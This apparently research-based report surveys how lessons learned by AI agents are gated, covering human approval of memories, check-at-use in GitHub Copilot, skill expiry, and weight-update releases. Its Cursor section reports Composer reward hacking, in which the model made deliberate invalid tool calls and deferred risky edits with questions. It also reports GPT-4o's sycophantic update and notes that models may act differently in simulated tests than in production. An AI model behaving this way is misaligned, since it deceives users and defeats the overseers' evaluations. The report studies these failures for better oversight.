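| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

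Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When violations depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each of the last two screens. Stating the combined effect also requires software that can work it out, which is probably harder for two sentences in a memory file than for a file copied from known sources.

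### Nine hours a week

Suppose an organisation's agents produce 400 candidates a week, and its gate sends 69% of them to a person, as GovMem did. At two minutes each, those 276 reviews would take about nine hours a week. GovMem's reviewers often disagreed, so the operator might want a second opinion on each item, which would raise the total to more than 18 hours.

Reviewers could get through 276 decisions faster, in about three hours, if they spent 38.6 seconds on each, the time Hossain and colleagues measured when people had the full log. But those people approved almost a third of the unsafe requests.

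### How carefully people approve

The largest recent study of human approval, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), tested approval of commands rather than memories. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

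Anthropic used the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers also knew they were working in a test environment, so developers might be more careful with their own projects. The drop over time may not be entirely due to fatigue, because people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Commenting on the study, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepted that confirmation fatigue is real but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about how well the automated check resists attack.

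In the first section's example, a reviewer who approved every good candidate but caught only 13.6% of the bad ones would raise the false-promotion rate from 10% to about 50%. Even if the true catch rate is several times higher, it would be a problem for a gate that relies on review.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence of carelessness, since most of the requests are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Reviewing a memory inbox is arguably more like reviewing a plan than answering a permission prompt, because people can do it between tasks and it concerns how the agent will work in future. However, people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a false statement in a memory.

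Developers give mixed accounts of how carefully they review permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People tend to overstate their own care, so actual review may be less careful than these figures suggest.

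Careless approval also causes damage outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. For instance, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` allows whatever code is in the script to run. The same problem arises when someone approves a skill with an attached script after reading only the skill's description.

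MemoSync had more encouraging results. Its users performed an average of 25 control actions, such as approving or editing a memory, compared with fewer than one in each of the other groups, yet they reported no greater workload. The agent's memory matched their wishes 88.0% of the time, compared with 77.6% for automatic memory and 66.2% for the shared file. When the researchers also counted whether each memory had the right scope, the lead over automatic memory was no longer statistically significant.

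This is decent evidence that people can review memories without finding it a burden, at least for about two hours. It doesn't isolate the effect of approval, because MemoSync also showed which memories the agent was using and checked afterwards whether it had followed them. A memory can also match the user's wishes and still be false. All 12 developers whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed earlier wanted agents to ask before storing a memory, but none had maintained an agent's memory continuously.

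### Asking less often

Supporters of human approval can accept most of this evidence and conclude that agents should ask less often. One way to do this is to sort candidates by risk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that classifies actions by how much damage they could do and whether the damage could be undone. The gate blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person.

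Applied to memory, such a gate might reject any note containing a password and store the container lesson in one developer's private memory without asking anyone. It would send any script that deletes data to a person for review. If only 40 of the 276 candidates needed review, the work would take 80 minutes. Risk is hard to recognise in ordinary language, though. "The user doesn't want to be asked for confirmation" reads like a harmless preference, but it may be the most dangerous line in the file because it could lead the agent to take destructive actions without asking.

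Letting users set these rules may not help much. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond the assigned task. Some participants first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. Participants who set rules blocked about 40% of the unassigned actions, compared with about 60% among those who had to approve every action. A person approved 133 of the 148 unassigned actions that went ahead under the rules. Some of the unassigned actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, were probably welcome.

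Munirathinam's design can also start allowing a type of write automatically after the reviewer makes a set number of consistent decisions. This is risky if the decisions are careless. A reviewer who reads none of the requests and approves 97% of them would approve ten in a row about 74% of the time. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue.

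Batching also saves time, because a reviewer who sees all the week's database notes together needs to recall the background only once. They are also more likely to notice a conflict. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a similar approach for actions, in which the user approves a plan instead of each step. It lists plans and diffs among the most informative things an approval screen can show. But batches should stay small, or they become as hard to check as a rewritten store.

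The simplest remedy is to propose fewer candidates. Auto Memory's background agent drafts nothing unless the evidence is strong, so many of its runs add nothing to the inbox. If the organisation's agents proposed 40 candidates a week instead of 400, a person could review them all in the same 80 minutes, but the agents would miss some good lessons.

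## Storing freely and checking at the moment of use

Most of the gates described so far are applied before anyone relies on a lesson, but a lesson that was true when approved can later become false. A reviewer who approves the container lesson on Monday can't know that the team will switch databases on Friday. Agents can instead store lessons fairly freely and check each one against its source just before using it. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) describes this as making trust "a runtime decision, not a property of the stored item."

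Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, measured what happens without such checks. They gave an agent 26 true items of knowledge about a simulated world, then changed the world without telling it. The agent succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on this knowledge while the items were still true, and on 6.3% once they had become false. A gate at writing could not have prevented this, because every item was true when the agent received it.

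### How Copilot checks a memory

GitHub designed Copilot to check its memories when it uses them. In GitHub's main example, Copilot is reviewing a pull request, a set of changes that a developer proposes to merge into the code. The developer has updated a version number in the client's code, the server's code and the documentation. Copilot infers that the version numbers must always match, and stores that rule with a reason and a citation to the line in each file.

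A later agent uses the memory as follows:

1. When a session starts, the software puts the repository's most recent memories into the agent's prompt.
2. The prompt tells the agent to read the cited lines on the current branch (the version of the code it is working on) before it applies a memory.
3. If the lines contradict the memory or no longer exist, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version.
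4. If the lines support the memory and it is useful, the prompt encourages the agent to store it again, which renews its date.

If a less experienced developer later changes the number in only one file, Copilot can point out the other two.

Abandoned branches are the strongest case for waiting to check a memory until an agent uses it. An agent might learn a logging convention from a branch that the team never merges, and nobody can know when the agent stores the convention that the branch will be abandoned. A later agent only has to check whether the code in front of it follows the convention. Copilot can keep facts from pull requests that developers closed without merging because it relies on this check to make them harmless.

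The check also takes little work. Discovering that three files must agree takes some insight, but checking it only requires rereading three lines, and GitHub saw no significant delay in its tests. Checking at use repeats the work for a frequently used memory, which a gate at writing would check only once, but it spends no effort on memories that no later task needs.

### GitHub's results

GitHub planted false memories in repositories to test whether agents would be misled by them. In every test case, the agents found the contradiction and corrected the memory. For a separate test on past pull requests, GitHub deliberately built a memory with an unusually large share of facts from abandoned branches. Using that memory raised the precision of Copilot's code reviews by 3% and their recall by 4%.

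The company also ran live comparisons, in which developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. They gave positive feedback on 77% of review comments written with memory and 75% of those written without it.

These are GitHub's own figures for its own product. They are good evidence that Copilot works better with this memory system than with no memory, but they don't show how much the checking contributes. If most of the stored facts were true anyway, an agent that never checked them might have done nearly as well. Measuring the effect of checking would take a third group, with memory but no check.

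### When the citation is fine and the memory is wrong

The planted memories were the easy case because they contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or missing lines. An agent that followed the citation could see the problem immediately.

Suppose instead that the container note cites the old page in the repository, which still contains the instruction to start the container. Every agent that checks the note will find that the page supports it and will renew the note. The check only confirms that a memory agrees with its source, so it doesn't catch a source that is out of date.

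GitHub's example has a subtler problem. The three lines show that the version numbers matched on a particular day, but not that they have to match. If a later agent finds a new number in one file and the old number in the other two, the team may have dropped the rule, or somebody may have made the mistake that the memory is meant to catch. The agent could wrongly change the memory instead of fixing the code.

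Models aren't very good at noticing when evidence is too weak to support a conclusion. The verifiers in *Memory Is a Derivation* admitted most of the unsupported memories. Claims about code are probably easier to check than claims about people's lives, but a rule inferred from three matching numbers also goes beyond its evidence.

*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) points out another weakness: a note can record where an agent checked a claim without recording what it saw there. Their system stores a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the exact content that supported the claim. If the content changes, the system withdraws the claim. If the new content isn't available, the system marks the claim as unprovable so the agent doesn't have to guess. Each digest covers a single table entry, because a change to one entry would otherwise cast doubt on everything that uses the file. In the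 paper's generated projects, checking whole files flagged about 88 of 96 behaviours when only about 17 were affected.

Agents using Haiku, the smaller of two models, did better with these records than with prose notes or no memory in all seven projects. The comparison was inconclusive for Sonnet because its agents often got a perfect score without the records.

A fingerprint detects change, though, not error. The container note would stay fresh as long as nobody edited the outdated page. If the rule about version numbers were anchored to the three lines, it would go stale with every release, even though the rule itself hadn't changed.

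### Preferences and procedures

GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (May 2026) announced that the memory now also covers personal preferences, such as commit style and tone. The code can't show that a developer likes short commit messages, but Copilot can cite the user's own words. According to GitHub's documentation, it then uses its "best judgment" to decide whether the preference still applies.

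A quotation stays accurate after the user changes their mind, and people rarely announce the change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark invalidates an earlier memory without openly contradicting it. The best model tested was 55.2% accurate. Asking the user would be more reliable, but it would bring back the interruptions that checking at use was supposed to avoid.

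Procedures are difficult to check for a different reason. An agent can confirm that the files and commands in a script still exist, but it needs a test to find out whether the script still works or is safe to run.

### A check that the agent can skip

GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (March 2026) claimed that Copilot validates memories before applying them, "so stale or inaccurate context is never used." That claim is too strong for the design in GitHub's engineering post, where the check is an instruction in the agent's prompt. The agent will usually follow the instruction, but it can skip the check or read the lines carelessly.

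In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) studied which memories agents check when they can't check them all. Each agent inherited six short memories and could look up the source records of two. One memory warned against repeating a certain discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning. In the first run, with six models, the agents looked up that memory's source in only 20.1% of cases. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning with neutral text, they looked it up in 66.9%. The agents apparently treated the firmly stated limit as settled and checked other memories instead.

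As a result, 77.3% of the decisions followed the outdated warning, and 34 of 150 followed the current record. When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups to show the agent the right record, the number following it rose to 145 of 150. The models could use the correction but mostly didn't look for it.

Copilot's agents don't face a limit of two lookups. With four lookups instead of two for the six memories, agents checked the warning 88.7% of the time. Adding one sentence that told agents to prefer memories that state a limit on something they might do also largely fixed the problem at two lookups. A better prompt may therefore help a lot, but where skipping a check would be harmful, it makes more sense for software to run the check and withhold the memory until the check succeeds.

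### Which memories are worth checking

An agent can't always check everything. In ERRAND's simulated world, each check uses actions that the agent could have spent on its task. An agent that checked eagerly, with no limit, spent 70.7% of its steps on checks. ERRAND's own method checks only when the answer is likely to matter enough, and otherwise relies on what the agent notices as it works. With no limit, this method spent 11.0% of its steps on checks. Even a capped version succeeded more often than the eager agent, by 4.5 percentage points.

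How much the answer matters depends on what the agent is about to do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address stored sixty days ago. An agent can reasonably send routine documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

Suppose the address has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check costs 1, and declining to ship costs 5. If the documents cost 4 to replace, shipping them unchecked has an expected cost of 0.4, less than the check costs. If the parcel is worth 500, shipping it unchecked has an expected cost of 50. Using a perfectly reliable check and declining only when the address is wrong has an expected cost of 1.5, because the agent always pays 1 for the check and loses 5 by declining one time in ten.

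Now suppose the check gives the right answer only 90% of the time. Even after it confirms the address, the address has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, so acting on it has an expected loss of about 6. That is more than the loss from declining, so the agent should decline without checking. A check at use therefore can't replace every other gate, because some actions need better evidence than the available check can give.

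Wang and colleagues tested this approach on 640 simulated tasks. Checking everything still let harmful actions through in 23.67% of cases, probably because some facts had no reliable check. Their gate let none through and spent 38% less on checks. It also approved every safe action, although it allowed fewer actions overall.

### Going back to the raw record

When a memory is a summary of a conversation, the agent can check it against the conversation. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system for this called TierMem, which keeps short summaries linked to a permanent log of what people said. A small model takes the question and the retrieved summaries, and either lets the agent answer from the summaries or sends the agent to the log. For instance, if a summary has reduced "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences", the agent needs to check the log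 before it can say whether a snack is safe.

On the LoCoMo conversations, TierMem answered 85.1% of questions correctly, compared with 75.5% from summaries alone and 87.3% when it always read the log. It used 54.1% fewer input tokens than always reading the log. That tradeoff is good for ordinary questions, but the small model caught only 71.7% of the cases in which the summary failed and the log had the answer. Like any other source, the log can also be out of date, for example if the user has moved since March without telling the agent.

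### The cost of keeping old versions

Free storage leaves outdated memories beside their replacements. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested how this affects retrieval, using 468 real facts that had changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. When the store kept every version, a similarity search for the current value ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time. Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but the model could still read the old one.

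That can be enough to mislead it. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four statements, always including the latest version of a fact, and told them that newer statements replace older ones. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated version reduced accuracy from 100% to 44.6% with Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% with Qwen3-14B. The outdated facts often matched common knowledge while the new ones were invented, so the effect may be smaller for a repository's conventions. Still, an agent that stores a corrected memory should also retire the old one, though this won't update any plan it has already built on the old fact.

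### Expiry and archiving

Checking at use misses memories that no agent uses, so these systems usually add expiry as a second gate. In January 2026, GitHub announced that Copilot's memories would expire after 28 days, a limit that now applies only to unused ones. Because a validated use may reset the timer, a fact must remain useful and consistent with its citations to last. The container note would meet both conditions for as long as the old page stayed up.

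Hermes Agent applies a similar rule to procedures. Nous Research's *Curator* describes a background job that runs at most once a week by default, after the agent has been idle for at least two hours. It marks a skill as stale after 14 days without use and archives it after 30. (A later passage on the same page gives 30 and 90 days, so owners may need to check their own settings.) The job skips skills that the owner has pinned or that a scheduled task refers to, even if the task is paused. It also gives new skills some time before archiving them, because zero uses is "absence of evidence, not proof the skill is disposable."

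By default, the curator manages only skills that the agent's background review created, not those the agent wrote at a user's request. In the documentation's sample report, it manages 43 skills and leaves 112 alone.

Hermes counts a use whenever it loads a skill into a conversation, whether or not the skill helps, so a misleading skill that matches many tasks will stay active. The curator would archive a good procedure for closing the accounts each quarter unless the owner pinned or scheduled it. That mistake is easy to undo, because the curator never deletes a skill automatically and the owner can restore it with one command.

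## Learning in the weights: a release process, or none at all

An owner can restore an archived skill with one command because the skill is a folder of text. A lesson in a model's weights isn't stored separately, so nobody can read it, confine it to one project or delete it on its own. People who build agents disagree about whether lessons from daily work belong in the weights at all.

### The case for text and the case for training

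Letta, a company that makes memory software for agents, argued in December 2025 that agents should do most of their learning in text. People can read and correct a text memory, and an agent can keep it when its owner switches to a newer model. Letta also wrote that "forgetting is trivial: just delete the tokens." Weight updates need careful data selection and human evaluation, which nobody can repeat every time an agent learns something. A vendor with millions of users would also have to train a separate model for each user or train one model on everyone's experience, which could leak one customer's information to another.

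Letta also argues that a written note can be much more useful feedback than a score. Reinforcement learning usually reduces a whole attempt to one number, while a note can record what went wrong, such as "the database container wasn't running."

Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, the founders of Engram, argue for learning in the weights in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast interview. Engram trains a small add-on to a model for each team, using the team's documents and conversations. Biderman would keep text memory, which he compares to sticky notes, but he thinks that "just rereading files is not going to make it." He mainly objects that retrieval only works if the agent knows what to look for. Lin gives the example of an agent that notices a link between two colleagues' research when nobody has asked about it. No search would run in that case, and she believes "these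 kinds of associations can only happen in weights." Biderman also says that an AI lab with a week to prepare for a mathematics olympiad would train its model rather than build it a catalogue of textbooks.

He also claims that a trained model can use 100 tokens to answer some questions that take the best general models 100,000. He offers no measurements for this, and both companies sell the approach they recommend.

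The two positions are closer than they appear. Letta expects agents to eventually distil their text memories into weights for efficiency. Biderman concedes that facts that change are hard to train into a model, and that it is difficult to train on a customer's data without "destroying the model".

Each side's own account also reveals a weakness. Letta conceded in *Memory Models: Towards Agents That Learn* (June 2026) that language models "do not reliably create durable context for future tasks." Its remedy is to train models to write better memories, which is itself a weight update, though one that teaches a general skill. Engram's examples include knowing who should handle a given problem, which changes when somebody leaves the team. Correcting that takes one edit if it is stored in a file, but another round of training if it is stored in the weights.

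So text looks like the better place for anything that changes or belongs to one customer. The case for training is stronger with broad skills, such as making edits that developers keep, because it's hard to see what note would teach such a skill. Training updates reach many people at once, and vendors normally put them through a release process.

### What each step of a release catches

Suppose an operator wants to train in the habit of checking for a missing service when every test fails with a connection error, along with thousands of other lessons from past sessions. A typical release has seven steps:

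| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the data | Passwords, failed runs, sessions that customers have excluded | False lessons that look like good ones |
| Train a candidate | Training that breaks down outright | A model that fits the data but learned the wrong thing from it |
| Run capability and safety tests | The loss of any ability that has a test | Whatever nobody wrote a test for |
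| Run it beside the old model | Changes in tone, length or method | What happens when people act on the answers |
| Release it to a small share of users | Common problems that show up quickly | Rare or slow harm, and harm that users enjoy |
| Monitor | Shifts in whatever the operator measures | Shifts in anything else |
| Revert to the old model | Nothing new, but it stops further harm from the release | Actions the model has already taken and notes it has already written |

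Filtering faces all the problems of the earlier gates, on a larger scale. If an operator trains on 10,000 lessons and 3.2% are wrong, as with GovMem's promotions, the update contains 320 wrong lessons, and no later step checks them individually.

In the testing step, the operator can apply the lower-bound test to the candidate model as a whole. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, Arjun Karanam of Trajectory recommends drawing the test tasks from real use, which should at least keep the tests close to the work. But Federico Cassano, who led the research on one of Cursor's coding models, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and try tricks in the simulation that it wouldn't use in production.

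Running two models side by side is simple for a chatbot, because both can answer the same question while the user sees only the old model's answer. With an agent, the two runs diverge after the first command, because each model's next step depends on what its last one did. The operator needs either a copy of the working environment for the new model or people who will use that model on their own work. According to AI Engineer's notes on a 2025 talk, Cursor's practical standard for an early Composer model was that its own developers would choose the model every day.

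A small release can miss a serious problem because it includes too few conversations. If a new model does something harmful in one conversation in 10,000, a release limited to 20,000 conversations has about a 14% chance of containing no case. Even if two or three cases occur, somebody still has to recognise them.

### Cursor: a new model every five hours

In its 2025 argument for text, Letta named one exception, a production model that did keep learning after release. This was the code-completion model in Cursor, an editor with a built-in coding agent. By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method on Composer, the model behind its agent. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each cycle has four stages:

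1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and converts the users' reactions into rewards.
2. It calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights, and applies the changes.
3. It runs the new version through several test suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Cursor moves this quickly because training on user reactions is noisy, and it works better when the data comes from the version that Cursor is about to change.

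Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in live A/B tests. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster.

These gains are plausible but small, and Cursor reports them for its own product without error margins. If the percentages are relative and 10% of conversations used to include a dissatisfied message, the new rate would be about 9.7%. A test would need around 140,000 conversations in each group to detect that difference four times in five. Cursor has enough traffic for this, but a company that trains a model on one team's work wouldn't, and would have to rely more on tests before release.

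Cursor also found two cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a better score without doing better work. In the first, Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to open a file. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt scores −0.4 on average, so the model does better by deliberately making an invalid call. Composer started making such calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

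In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It therefore learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. This was harder to spot than the first case, because asking is often right and any single conversation could look like good behaviour. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling, and changed the reward. The tests before release had presumably passed at least one affected version.

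Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users complain when the work isn't done. They write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model "by definition." That is true, but the main difficulty is making the reward capture what users want. A user who doesn't notice a security hole will keep the edit and not complain. Reward hacking recurred in the later Composer 2.5, and Cursor traced it to the large number of artificial tasks used in training.

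The pace also makes errors harder to find. At one release every five hours, a process that wrongly passes one version in 100 would make that mistake about every three weeks. If the damage then took three days to notice, Cursor could have released 14 more versions, each trained from the last, and would have to work out which version to restore.

### GPT-4o: the update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI took about three days to notice the problem. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually candid account of how the update got through the release process.

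OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

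The candidate then went through most of the steps in the table. The offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems and its published rules for the model discouraged flattery.

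Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the model's good numbers than to this vague warning, and later called that the wrong decision.

The release started on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT's model receives before each conversation). On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours, so changing the prompt was the faster way to address a fault in the weights. The prompt may also have contributed to the fault. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could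 explain the flattery.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A false line in one developer's memory file can't do harm on that scale. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals were so clearly different from the goals OpenAI wanted.

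OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, block a release even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes offer an early version to volunteers, and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

OpenAI has released newer models since then. Its account dates from the week after the rollback, so it describes what OpenAI planned to do, not whether the changes worked. The underlying risk has grown in one respect, because people can now have less time to notice problems between updates. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which left months between them. Less than a year later, Cursor was training on user reactions several times a day.

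The case also complicates the evidence on human approval. People who click through permission prompts miss most of the dangerous ones, but here a few experienced testers with time to explore noticed something wrong that had not shown up in any measurement. A release process should probably let such testers stop a release without having to prove what is wrong.

### One update, thousands of lessons

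Even a careful release process tests the update as a whole. In the earlier example of 200 tasks, a procedure won 20 and lost 8, and the operator knew the procedure had caused the losses because nothing else had changed. If a weight update with 1,000 lessons gave the same result, the 8 losses could come from one bad lesson or from many. The operator can accept the whole update, reject it, or train again with different data and hope that the losses disappear.

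Removing a lesson after training is harder still. Training proceeds in small steps, and each step starts from the weights that the last one produced:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ − *η* *g*ₜ(*θ*ₜ)

Here *θ*ₜ is the weights before step *t*, *g*ₜ is the direction of change calculated from that step's examples, and *η* sets the size of the step. If a false lesson entered at step 3, subtracting that step's change from the final weights wouldn't remove it cleanly, because every later step started from weights that already contained it. To be sure of removing it, the operator has to restore the weights from before step 3 and rerun the training from there without the bad examples. According to Letta, large models take up too much storage for anyone to keep a full copy after every lesson.

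Training on new lessons can also damage unrelated abilities, because the same weights serve both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Adding a line to a text store may distract the model from an older line, but it leaves the older line unchanged.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

Forgetting is a particular problem for methods in which a model trains itself. The best-known recent example is SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. The model reads a new text and writes a "self-edit", which contains training material for itself and sometimes training settings. In the main experiment, the self-edit was a list of statements that follow from the text. The model trains on that list and then answers questions about the text without access to it.

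An outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. For each text, the model writes several self-edits, and the software trains and tests a separate copy of the model on each. It then trains the original model to write more like the self-edit that helped most. This is a kind of promotion by test, and it is slow because scoring one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round of 50 texts with five self-edits each would take two to three hours if the software scored them one after another.

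Zweiger and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, and short passages from a reading-comprehension dataset. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly after learning one passage and after learning 200 together.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own notes, without the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
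| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and its own notes, with the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the raw passage did almost nothing, so the wording of a lesson matters a great deal in training. Training on SEAL's notes also worked better than training on notes from a much stronger model, but the trained model still got more than half of the questions wrong. The researchers chose these passages because the model could understand them fully when they were in its context window, so for such material a note in the context window would work much better than a weight update.

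In a second test, on small visual puzzles, SEAL's self-edits chose how to vary the examples and how to train. These edits led to the right answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% without the outer loop. The result comes from five attempts at each of eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because a one-billion-parameter model could solve them with suitable training.

When the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones declined gradually but didn't collapse. Zweiger and colleagues had made no attempt to prevent forgetting. They suggest penalising edits that make the model worse at earlier tasks, which would be a sensible addition to any gate of this sort.

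The gate would also pass a false passage as easily as a true one, because it tests the model on questions whose answers come from the passage itself. An agent that trained itself on the outdated page about the test database would learn the wrong lesson and could still pass. SEAL also needs a set of questions for every text. The researchers propose letting the model write them, which would make the check easier to run but less independent.

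*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (January 2026), a successor to SEAL, defines a self-edit much more broadly, as any executable procedure a system uses to change itself to do better at a task. This could include collecting new data, changing how the model behaves at run time or rewriting the software around it. But the study, like SEAL, limits self-edits to training data and training settings. This limit keeps the experiment manageable. It would also be a good safety rule for a deployed agent, because an operator who allows arbitrary code has to gate a program as well as a lesson.

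### Small add-ons

SEAL's trained changes sit in a small add-on, and so do Engram's. The most common kind is called LoRA. It leaves a table of weights *W* as it was and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the add-on holds about 131,000 numbers, or about 0.8% of that total.

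Add-ons solve several of the problems with weight updates. They are small enough that an operator can keep every version. One team's add-on need not affect any other team, which also reduces the risk of leaking private data between customers. The operator can always undo a whole add-on by unloading it, which restores the original model exactly.

It doesn't help with a single lesson, however. Engram trains one add-on on everything in a team's workspace, so removing one false belief still means training the add-on again, although that takes much less compute than retraining a full model. An operator could instead keep a separate add-on for each lesson. That would make lessons easy to delete, but loading hundreds of add-ons together would combine changes that nobody has tested together. Letta's strongest practical argument is that an add-on is tied to the model it was trained with, so an owner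 who moves to a newer model can keep the text memories but not the add-on.

### Changes approved in advance

Regulators have faced a version of this problem with medical software, where each new release used to raise the question of a new application. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now lets a manufacturer describe future changes when it first applies to sell a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts for such a plan:

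- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol covers how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and roll out updates.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The agency reviews the plan once, as part of the application, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps this approach. The guidance isn't binding, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still need a new application.

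Suppose a company sells software that assesses photographs of skin lesions. Its plan might allow retraining every three months on new images from the same type of camera, provided that the new version misses no more cancers than the old one on a fixed test set. The plan would not cover adding a new type of camera. In slides on a related draft for all medical devices, the FDA asked manufacturers to define acceptance criteria beforehand. Otherwise, a company that has already paid for a new version will be tempted to choose a standard that the version meets. According to the consultancy RegDesk, an earlier draft also asked manufacturers to state whether software or people would put each change into effect.

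The European Union's AI Act contains a similar idea for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. If a provider makes a "substantial modification", the result counts as a new system and needs its own conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under *Recital 128*, changes to the algorithm and performance of a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them in the original check.

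*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, examines how far this exception reaches. The learning has to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly, to avoid later assessments. A plan as broad as "the model will improve with use" would provide no gate, so the exception's effect depends largely on how specific assessors require plans to be.

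The line between a routine update and a substantial one was still unclear in June 2026, when the EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines. CERRE's doubtful cases include routine retraining on new data of the same kind, and a vendor replacing the general-purpose model in its recruitment system with a newer version. CERRE suggests that the guidelines should also consider changes to system prompts, tools and the software around a model. Under that approach, a company couldn't avoid the rule just by storing its agent's lessons as text.

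The EU's Joint Research Centre has proposed measuring how much a modification changes a general-purpose model's behaviour, for example by comparing the old and new models' answers one by one. This would reveal changes that don't show up in an average score, since two versions can both score 80% and still disagree on many questions.

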